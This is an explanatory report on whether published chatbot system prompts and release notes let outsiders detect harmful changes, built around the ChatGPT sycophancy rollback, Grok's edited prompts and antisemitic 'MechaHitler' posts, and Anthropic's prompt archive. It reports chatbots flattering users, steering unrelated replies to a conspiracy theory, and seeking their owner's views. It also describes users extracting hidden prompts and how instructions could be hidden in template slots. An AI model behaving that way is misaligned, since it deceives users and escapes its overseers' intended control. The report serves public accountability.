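# Published system prompts and model release notes after chatbot failures: what they let outsiders detect

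## What can change in a chatbot, and which changes can the public see?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok is an online service that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The companies run their chatbots on servers and can change them at any time without asking users to install anything. Some changes cause a regression, meaning that the chatbot behaves worse in some respect, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT caused sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI responded with a rollback, returning users to the earlier version. In May 2025 Grok kept steering unrelated conversations to one political subject after someone edited its system prompt, the text that a company places before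 the user's messages to tell the model how to behave.

Both companies offered disclosure as part of the remedy. xAI put Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI promised to announce every update to ChatGPT's models and to hold back a release until staff resolve any behaviour problems. Anthropic had been publishing Claude's prompts since August 2024, before either incident. How useful these measures are depends on how much of a chatbot they cover, and a company can change several parts of a chatbot separately.

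### From the user's message to the answer

A message typed into a chat app passes through most of the layers below before the user gets an answer. Companies don't document how quickly most of these layers can be changed, so the table gives the speeds that the design of such systems allows.

| Layer | Who can change it, and how fast | Trace outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Engineers, within minutes; continuous training also shifts it; users and administrators control parts of it | The app may show which model answered |
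| System prompt | Any employee with access, within minutes | New wording, if the company publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Tool instructions | The same people, equally fast | New habits, such as more frequent web searches |
| Stored memory | The user, by chatting; the company, by changing what the software saves | Differences between one user's chats and another's |
| Model weights | A training team, over a much longer period | Sometimes a new name or a release note, otherwise only different answers |
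| Reasoning effort | Product staff, at once; users, where the app offers a choice | Shorter or longer waits, better or worse answers |
| Output filters | Safety staff, often quickly | Refusals with no visible cause |

The router is software that decides which model answers a given message. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's router with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to GPT-5's system card, a safety document for the launch, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included users switching models, so its choices could change without anyone deciding on a particular change. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took GPT-5 for a single model. Those users will mistake a switch between models for a change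 to GPT-5 itself.

OpenAI soon let users see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Decoder reported that by March 2026 OpenAI had moved automatic switching into a settings menu. OpenAI also gives administrators of business accounts some control over it. As of late 2026, users choose a thinking level themselves, but ChatGPT may still switch to another model once they reach a usage limit, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

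A company can also change the system prompt, which can greatly affect how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature, on custom system instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about system prompts, asked ChatGPT for the study-mode text in several ways, got the same words each time and concluded that they were probably genuine. Outsiders can get a partial view of unpublished prompts this way, though they can seldom confirm that the text is accurate.

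Companies usually write the prompt as a template, and software fills in details such as the date or the user's settings when a chat starts. xAI publishes Grok's prompts as templates written in the template language Jinja. The Grok 3 template of May 2025, which the Chinese developer platform Volcengine (2025) reposted, adds a line about web search to the prompt unless a setting disables search, and adds a passage about memory only when memory is on. Two people can therefore get different prompts from the same template, and a reader of the template cannot tell which settings xAI has switched on for whom.

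Tool instructions often sit inside the same prompt. According to the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, a system or developer message lists the tools and how to call them (OpenAI, 2025). The model writes a call, then software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation for the model to use as it continues. Tool instructions can make a prompt long. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, put a leaked prompt for Claude 4 at about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), over a tenth of all the text the model could take in at once. The instructions in the previous Claude prompt were to offer a web search when one might help, but the new ones were to search immediately for anything time-sensitive. Tools also bring in material that no company controls. In July 2025 xAI admitted that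 Grok 4, when users asked for its surname, had searched the web and picked up a viral meme about an earlier Grok scandal.

Stored memory holds details from a user's earlier chats, so it differs from person to person. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI found that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. When a conversation grows longer than the model can process, ChatGPT drops part of the history, and OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that the user may not know which parts remain.

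All this text goes to the model, which responds according to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces an update. Staff take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Outsiders could not have found an instruction to flatter users, because nobody had written one.

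The same account shows why prompts can change faster than weights. A prompt is text that software places at the start of a chat, so a new version can take effect with the next conversation. New weights require training, automated tests, trials by staff and an experiment on a small share of users. Even going back to existing weights takes time. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery, and started the rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable.

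Companies therefore use the prompt to patch the model until they can retrain it. The Claude 3.7 prompt included corrections for well-known mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Breunig noticed that the Claude 4 prompt no longer had these corrections and that the new model counted letters correctly without them. Breunig inferred that training had fixed the mistakes instead. If so, when a line disappears from a published prompt, the company may have trained the behaviour into the model's weights, where outsiders can't read it.

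Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends this setting with each request. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on March 4, 2026, to shorten long waits. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

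Companies publish least about the filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. OpenAI says on its help page that GPT-5.6 has "real-time checks and monitoring" as well as protections trained into the model, and that these safeguards can occasionally affect legitimate requests. A user whose request is refused usually cannot tell whether the checks or the model's training caused the refusal.

### Why the app and the API can behave differently

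Developers reach the same models through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a model and receive its answers. They write their own instructions and choose their own tools, which leaves out much of the company's product layer. Anthropic states in *System prompts* that its prompt for the Claude apps does not apply to the API.

Models used through the API may also have hidden instructions. OpenAI warned in the Model Spec that it may insert system messages that developers may not know about. Willison tested this in August 2025 by asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API. GPT-5 gave the right date, although the request had not supplied it, and did so again in French when Willison added a system prompt asking for French. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like the hidden text, which included a default level of wordiness and a line that seems to set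 reasoning effort. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but could not confirm it.

The difference matters to anyone trying to catch regressions from outside. Anthropic found that its Claude Code problems in the spring of 2026 had not affected the API. A researcher who tested Claude only through the API that March would have found nothing wrong, even though programmers were justifiably complaining about Claude Code.

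### Four kinds of disclosure

If a company publishes two dated versions of a system prompt, anyone can make a diff, a line-by-line comparison that shows exactly what the company added and removed. The Claude 4 prompt, for example, gained an instruction never to open a reply by praising the user's question, which Breunig read as a response to OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy a month earlier. But a diff cannot show changes outside the prompt or confirm that the published text is the text in use.

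The wording of a prompt also does not reliably reveal its effect. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the Claude Code prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. An outsider would have read this as a request for brevity, and weeks of internal testing had turned up no problem. Staff later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines one at a time, and found that this line had lowered performance by 3% on one test.

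A release note is a dated public entry in which a company announces that a model or product has changed and, to some degree, how. It can cover layers that prompt text leaves out, including weights, routing and reasoning effort, but readers get only the company's description. The April 25, 2025, entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update that OpenAI withdrew days later. It listed better-timed memory saving, stronger science and mathematics, and a model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Readers would have learned from it that ChatGPT had changed, but nothing about flattery. In January 2026, OpenAI used the same page to announce a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, which it described as more conversational, but did not include the prompt's text.

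Some of this vagueness may be hard to avoid. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it would like to say exactly how an updated model's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating those differences was still a research problem. Release notes can also be scattered. Anthropic keeps separate logs for the API, the apps and Claude Code, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and a change to one product may not appear in the logs for the others.

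A document of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, gives outsiders a standard to judge a chatbot against. Without one, a user who finds a chatbot fawning cannot tell whether the company intended that. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so the update was a failure by OpenAI's own rules. However, the Spec does not show how the current product behaves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec for a point zero to three months ahead, that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and that it covers "the model, not the entire product". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios with which OpenAI has tried to measure the gap between the Spec and the model's behaviour. Some of the Spec's promises remain hard to check. For example, OpenAI promises never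 to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, which an outsider could verify only by reading those messages.

A postmortem is a company's published account of what went wrong in an incident and what it will change. It can reveal facts that no other disclosure would. OpenAI disclosed in its postmortem of the April 2025 incident that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway because the users in its trial liked it. But companies publish postmortems only after the harm, and only for the incidents they choose to explain. Outsiders can rarely test a postmortem's account of the causes unless another disclosure contradicts it, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

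### Announced, unannounced and accidental changes

Companies announce some changes, make others deliberately without announcing them, and make others by accident. One update can include both deliberate and accidental changes. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 on its Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update unintentionally shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI recorded both changes in a release note dated February 4, 25 days after the update and the same day it restored the Extended setting.

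A deliberate change can also have an unplanned effect. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o on purpose and issued a note about it, but did not intend to make the model flatter users. Although fuller notes would have told users more about the retraining, a company cannot announce a change it does not know it made. A promise to disclose every update therefore helps the public learn about deliberate changes more than accidental ones, unless the company's own tests catch the accidental ones.

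An accidental change can stay hidden even from the company that made it, as Anthropic found in 2026. On March 26 it changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several rounds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Two other changes, to reasoning effort and to the system prompt, had affected different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. At first staff could hardly distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

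Anthropic credited users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples with helping it identify and fix the faults. In this case, users gave the warning and the company's disclosure explained the faults afterward. This report examines the record of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 to see whether published prompts and release notes can also help outsiders notice harm, mostly explain harm that users have already noticed, or only reassure the public.

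## Did xAI's published Grok prompts match the ones it was running?

xAI's published Grok prompts differed from the ones it was running at least once. In July 2025, xAI quoted three instructions that it blamed for a run of antisemitic posts by Grok, and at least one of them had never appeared in the prompts the company had been publishing since May. Outsiders rarely get to compare a public prompt with the text a chatbot was using. xAI had started publishing its prompts after two earlier scandals, both of which it blamed on unapproved edits to the system prompt.

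### The unapproved edits of February and May 2025

Grok answers people in its own app, on grok.com, and as a reply bot on Elon Musk's social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed this and said an xAI employee who used to work at OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval.

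xAI had no public archive of prompts at that time, but it did not try to stop users from extracting them. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduced a post in which Babuschkin defended this openness. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", Babuschkin wrote, adding that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. Babuschkin later deleted the post.

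Removing the instruction did not fully restore Grok's earlier behaviour. Its answers to the same questions stayed milder, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests from April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. New search results could also have changed the answers, since Grok searches the web and X. When someone asked xAI to disclose any controls beyond the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point". xAI's promises in May covered only prompts.

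The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, and affected the reply bot on X. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. Another asked how a baseball player had performed and also got an answer about white genocide. When people complained, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern that day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might have been a side effect of the same edit, but xAI did not clarify whether it was.

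On May 16, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had caused the replies about South Africa and that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It also did not disclose how the edit had changed Grok, as the AI education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Outsiders' only source for the wording was Grok's replies to users, according to which the prompt required it to treat the "white genocide" theory as real and to mention it even in unrelated answers. Chatbots can produce false accounts of their prompts, though this one fitted what users were seeing.

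### What did xAI promise?

xAI made three promises in its May statement:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on changes.
- It would tighten its review process so that employees could not change a prompt on their own.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Anthropic had been publishing its system prompts for nine months when xAI put Grok's on GitHub, although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called xAI the first leading AI company to do so. On GitHub, each saved change to a file, called a commit, has a date and a diff, so readers can see what changed without keeping old copies to compare. But a commit only records when xAI changed the public file. Grok may have started using the new wording earlier or later, or may never have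 used it.

The first promise also did little to address the problem that led to it. An employee who evades review has no reason to update a public copy of the prompt. If xAI had been publishing its prompts by hand in early May, the May 14 edit would probably have been missing from GitHub, and the public would still have learned of it from Grok's strange replies.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

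In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it after it told users that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

Over that holiday weekend, xAI added two politically charged instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. The Verge covered the change in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* has the change in place by Sunday, July 6, but Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI-risk nonprofit CivAI, dated it to Monday in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk’s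 Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Hansen considered the new prompt more aggressive than the May version, which only told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting from users. xAI paused the bot's replies that evening. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which let people manipulate it.

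Late on July 11, xAI published a different and much more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to "an upstream code path" had added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. To find the cause, staff ran ablations, experiments in which they take out parts of a prompt and see how the answers change. They blamed three lines:

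- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should pick up the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values. They had also made it go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

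Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. Anyone who read the repository on July 7 or 8 would instead have found a similar instruction about politically incorrect claims. Many people blamed that instruction, including The Decoder, which attributed Grok's praise of Hitler to it. xAI did not list it among the instructions it blamed.

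Outsiders can't determine which account is right because only xAI has the full prompt that was running. The company also had a motive to blame leftover code rather than an instruction it had deliberately added a day or two earlier. Its actions are mixed evidence. After the antisemitic posts, it removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes, but kept it in the prompt for the newer Grok 4. On July 15, according to the New York Times analysis, xAI restored an earlier prompt that included the permission. The published and unpublished lines may also have caused the posts together.

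The July incident also tested the promises about review and monitoring. xAI did not describe the July 7 update as unauthorized, so its reviewers must have either let the change through or not been checking that part of the code. xAI wrote that it observed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and started investigating immediately. If so, the bot stayed online for at least three hours after staff knew of the problem.

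Journalists were already reading the public prompt during those hours. Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's article at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time on July 8, about nine hours after the faulty update and seven hours before the shutdown. The article reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right and quoted the two new public instructions. It could not mention the deprecated instructions running at the time because nobody outside xAI had seen them.

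### The fixes of July 15

A week later, xAI disclosed two problems with Grok 4 and published the wording of its fixes. First, the search for Grok's surname had turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. Second, when users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so it could align itself with the company.

Grok 4's published prompt contained an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of controversial topics, but none to consult Musk. Willison's explanation, which The Decoder considered the most likely, was that the model had learned in training that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. If so, the published prompt could have been accurate and still given no warning that Grok would consult Musk.

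Willison (2025) linked to the commits with the fixes. One added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, in a separate file, added an instruction for Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later appended "even when asked" to the second instruction. Here the repository worked much as xAI had promised, since the company described the faults and anyone could read the exact wording of its fixes.

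Even so, readers had to track several files. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, says a commit on July 12 added the sentence about independent analysis to the "Ask Grok" prompt for X, three days before xAI announced the fixes for Grok 4. After the announcement, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that Grok 4's public prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims. Someone who had read only that xAI had deleted this instruction from Grok 3's prompt could easily have thought it was gone from Grok altogether.

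The table sets the main instructions from July 2025 against the public record.

| Instruction | In the published prompts? | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Yes | Public by July 7 at the latest |
| Do not shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims | Yes | In use by July 6; gone from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts; back on X by July 15 |
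| Tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct | No, according to Willison | Live for 16 hours from late on July 7 |
| Answer from independent analysis, not from the beliefs of Musk or xAI | Yes | In the "Ask Grok" prompt on July 12; part of the Grok 4 fixes announced on July 15 |
| Do not trust outside sources about Grok's identity | Yes | Part of the Grok 4 fixes announced on July 15 |

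### Why a published template does not prove what the model received

The simplest weakness was that someone at xAI had to update the repository by hand. Willison called this process "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged xAI to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. Automation would prevent staff from forgetting updates, and each commit would be dated close to when the change affected users.

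How much more automatic copying would achieve depends on where in the system it happens. The deprecated lines of July 7 entered the prompt through a separate code path, so a script that copied only the official prompt file to GitHub would have missed them. To catch such lines, xAI would have to record the prompt after all the software that contributes to it has finished, just before the model receives it.

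Recording the text at that point would also capture what software puts into the slots in xAI's templates when a chat starts. The public file contains only the name of each slot, and a slot can hold an instruction as easily as a date. A demonstration by recombine-ai relies on this weakness. Suppose a template has a slot for custom instructions, which in an ordinary chat might hold a user's request for short answers. Someone with access to xAI's servers could fill the same slot with an order to bring up South Africa, and the published template would not change.

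The criticism is that outsiders couldn't tell from the repository whether xAI had hidden instructions in the slots. There is no evidence that it has. Publishing every finished prompt would expose users' names, saved memories and other private details, but xAI could publish a finished prompt for an invented user, along with any text of its own that it puts in the slots.

The repository also covers only some of Grok's products. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the repository's contents in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*: prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, the "Grok Explain" feature and the reply bot on X, plus the short texts that xAI inserts before developers' API requests. The institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts.

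The institute did not list any prompts for Grok's personas, the characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing many of these prompts by mistake. They included ones for a romantic anime companion, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" who was supposed to spend a lot of time on the forum 4chan and keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. Those instructions would matter to anyone worried about Grok's effect on vulnerable users.

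Outsiders can try to check the repository by getting Grok to repeat its prompt. Unlike a published template, the prompt the model receives includes whatever the slots contain. But the results can be hard to interpret. In July 2025, an anonymous user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version that then cost $300 a month, asked for its system prompt and got a refusal. When asked whether its instructions forbade it to reveal them, the model answered "Yes". Willison first thought this meant xAI was protecting the prompt. It then emerged that the app might instead be failing to display certain formatting tags in the text.

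Another user did get a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, but Willison cautioned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. Publishing a prompt can therefore make extraction a less reliable check, because a chatbot with web search may repeat the public version instead of the one it is running.

Missing text also limits what researchers can do with the archive. The Decoder reports that The New York Times used xAI's past system prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok through the API and asked them 41 political questions from the research organization NORC. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May 16 version declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the early July version answered that the data suggested the left. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions,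 especially those about government and the economy, though its answers still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. A business product that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

The experiment is good evidence that the wording of Grok's prompts strongly affected its political answers. But it can't recreate what people on X saw on July 8 unless the reporters also added the deprecated instructions. Even then, their copy of the prompt would be incomplete, because xAI quoted only the three lines it blamed.

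### The repository since late 2025

In autumn 2025, Grok's web version changed again without official explanation. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes tests in which Grok 4 scored ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning stronger validation. In October, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. Scores through the API averaged 24.8 both times.

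The API results held steady, so new model weights are an unlikely cause. Something in the web product had probably changed. It may have been the system prompt, but a change to web search or routing could have looked the same from outside. On November 7, Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. xAI provided no official documentation.

By the end of May 2026, the repository had gone six months without a commit, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects. People had opened three new issues (comments or problem reports) in the previous 30 days, and SourcePulse rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive", which doesn't fit well with the promise of public feedback. xAI had revised its prompts several times in one week of July 2025, so leaving them unchanged for half a year would be a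 sharp break from its usual practice, though that could in theory explain the lack of commits. Willison, who had followed the repository closely in 2025, wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

By autumn 2026, xAI's current model was Grok 4.7, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). The repository can include that model's prompt only if xAI started updating it again after May. Outsiders can learn little about Grok 4.7 from the Grok 3 and Grok 4 prompts, because companies often rewrite a prompt to suit a new model. Newer products are even harder to follow. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* cites a discussion in which users pointed out that Grok Bot, an assistant for office teams, runs on an undisclosed backend that can change over time. Version 1.0 came out on November 2, 2026, and works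 inside Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026).

The older published text has still been useful to xAI's critics. In January 2026, while X users were having Grok undress women in photographs, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) pointed to a line in the public prompt about image requests, which said that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. Salvaggio argued that this could make the model less likely to apply its warnings about child abuse material.

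In July 2026, lawyers for the British member of parliament Jess Asato published a claim against xAI over sexualized images of her. The claim cites instructions that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and told it to assume good intent, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). These instructions had been posted publicly, according to AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI*. xAI had not yet filed a defence. In a case like this, a court may need to know whether Grok was running the published text when it made the images.

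xAI, which made the promises of May 2025, is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also owns X. xAI's GitHub account still uses that name, but the description of its programming tool, *grok-build*, uses the name SpaceXAI, and the company's website was using SpaceXSI by November 2026.

xAI still publishes some prompts. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, including the main system prompt and another for the subagents, the helper models that the tool gives parts of a job. Willison noted that all the code arrived in a single commit. Outsiders could therefore read the prompts as they stood that day, but had no earlier versions to compare them with.

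## What does Anthropic publish of Claude's system prompts, and what does it leave out?

Anthropic keeps dated versions of Claude's system prompts online, so readers can follow changes in the wording back to July 2024. But the archive covers only the core prompt for Claude's chat apps. Anthropic leaves out the instructions for tools and for many features, and in late 2026 it acknowledged that some chats use other versions of the core prompt, which it doesn't publish.

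Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced the archive on August 26, 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. The ChatGPT and Grok incidents came months later, so Anthropic was not responding to them. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, wrote that Anthropic began with prompts for three models, all dated July 12, and promised to update the page as the prompts changed. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* took the promise to mean periodic notes with the prompts currently in use on Claude's website and in its phone apps. Anthropic excluded the API from the start.

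Some people in the industry worried that publishing the prompts would help attackers. The security researchers ITPro interviewed thought the extra risk was small. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro pointed out that many attacks begin by getting a model to forget its system prompt, whatever it contains. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs expected attackers to get the prompts anyway, so he thought publication would mostly inform ordinary users.

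### What is in the archive?

The earliest entries were short. The prompt for Claude 3 Haiku was a single sentence, according to jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*. The 2026 prompts run to several pages, with separate sections on child safety, politics, users' wellbeing and other subjects.

Anthropic sells Claude in several model families, from the fast Haiku models through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, the most capable. On August 16, 2026, the archive's index page listed 29 dated entries for 17 models. Twelve of these were revisions, and the rest were each model's first entry. The index had no entry for Claude Sonnet 5, although Anthropic had already described it as publicly available in another prompt.

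Anthropic later added three revisions to its *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) and two to its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The latter is an Indonesian edition of a page, but its prompts are in English. These revisions and the first prompt for Fable 5.1 brought the total to at least 35 entries and 17 revisions by late November.

| Date of revision | Models |
|---|---|
| September 9, October 22 and November 22, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 |
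| July 31 and August 5, 2025 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| November 19, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| January 18, 2026 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| October 7 and 23, 2026 | Haiku 4.5 |
| October 30, 2026 | Opus 5 |
| November 9, 2026 | Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 |

In spring 2026, Anthropic said that it put updates between versions in bold. Bold type can show new wording but not deletions, so a reader who relied on it would have missed any rule that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic has since stopped bolding changes in new revisions, and it now notes on the Haiku 4.5 page that only the January 2026 version marks its changes. To find later changes, readers have to diff the versions themselves.

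Anthropic doesn't explain individual changes, either. On the index page, it says only that it updates the prompt periodically to improve Claude's responses. Its separate *Release notes* for the apps don't explain them. For example, the entry for September 1, 2026, announces Fable 5.1 and links to a blog post but doesn't mention the new prompt.

The exact wording of a prompt can be informative even without an explanation. In the Opus 5 prompt of October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic told Claude not to answer voting questions by pointing people to the candidate or party associated with their personal characteristics. On November 9, six days after the vote, it loosened that sentence and added a long paragraph about helping people decide how to vote. Claude may now name a candidate who fits a user's views, but not a party, and it may not fill out a ballot. Anyone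 studying chatbots' political influence can quote both versions, but the page doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change or why it did so after the election.

The same revision contains a smaller, easily missed change. In October, Anthropic said its Fable models had additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research on language models). In November, when Fable 5.2 was the current version, the description covered only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have lifted a restriction on AI research, or it may only have shortened the description.

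### Does a fixed model have a fixed prompt?

In August 2026, the archive had only one entry for each model from Claude 4.6 onward, so Anthropic appeared to have stopped revising prompts between model releases. Anthropic explained that since that generation, each model ID (the name developers use to request a model through the API) had been a single fixed snapshot, "so those models have one entry".

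The explanation doesn't support the conclusion. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, and Anthropic can change the app's prompt without changing them. For example, the January and November 2026 prompts for Haiku 4.5 were very different, but Anthropic gave the same model ID in both, ending in the date October 1, 2025. Model IDs are also used mainly in the API, where the published prompts don't apply.

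A single entry for a model could mean that Anthropic had not changed the prompt, or that it had changed the prompt without adding the new version to the archive. Some of the published details had gone out of date. Fable 5's only entry, from June 9, listed Opus 4.8 as the newest Opus model, but Opus 5 had its own prompt by July 24. Either Fable 5 was still running the June text in August and giving users old information about Anthropic's products, or the archive was missing a revision.

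The gap for Haiku 4.5 matters more. Its page has no entry between January 18 and October 7, 2026. The October prompt has much stricter rules on self-harm, eating disorders and child safety, including a ban on suggesting painful or shocking sensations as a substitute for self-harm. Anthropic had put nearly the same ban in Fable 5's prompt by June. People using the older, faster model may have gone without that wording for months, or Anthropic may have added it earlier and logged it late. The archive fits both explanations.

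Anthropic has revised Opus 5's prompt twice, so not all newer models keep a single entry. Anthropic has removed the August explanation from the index and now says that some models have multiple dated entries.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) contains its system prompt, and *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the one it replaced. These are German and Russian editions, but the prompts are in English. Because the two prompts are for different models, a line that appears only in the newer one may reflect a change of policy or just correct unwanted behavior in the new model.

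The longest addition concerns copyright. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part. Once it has refused, it must keep refusing reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Anthropic also banned drawings of known characters, mascots and brand figures, including those Claude makes by writing code. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead.

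In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) tried that request on Fable 5.1 and got the axolotl in almost the same words. This is good evidence that the published passage was in use, because a model is unlikely to produce such an odd substitute by chance. Few lines in a system prompt are distinctive enough to check this way.

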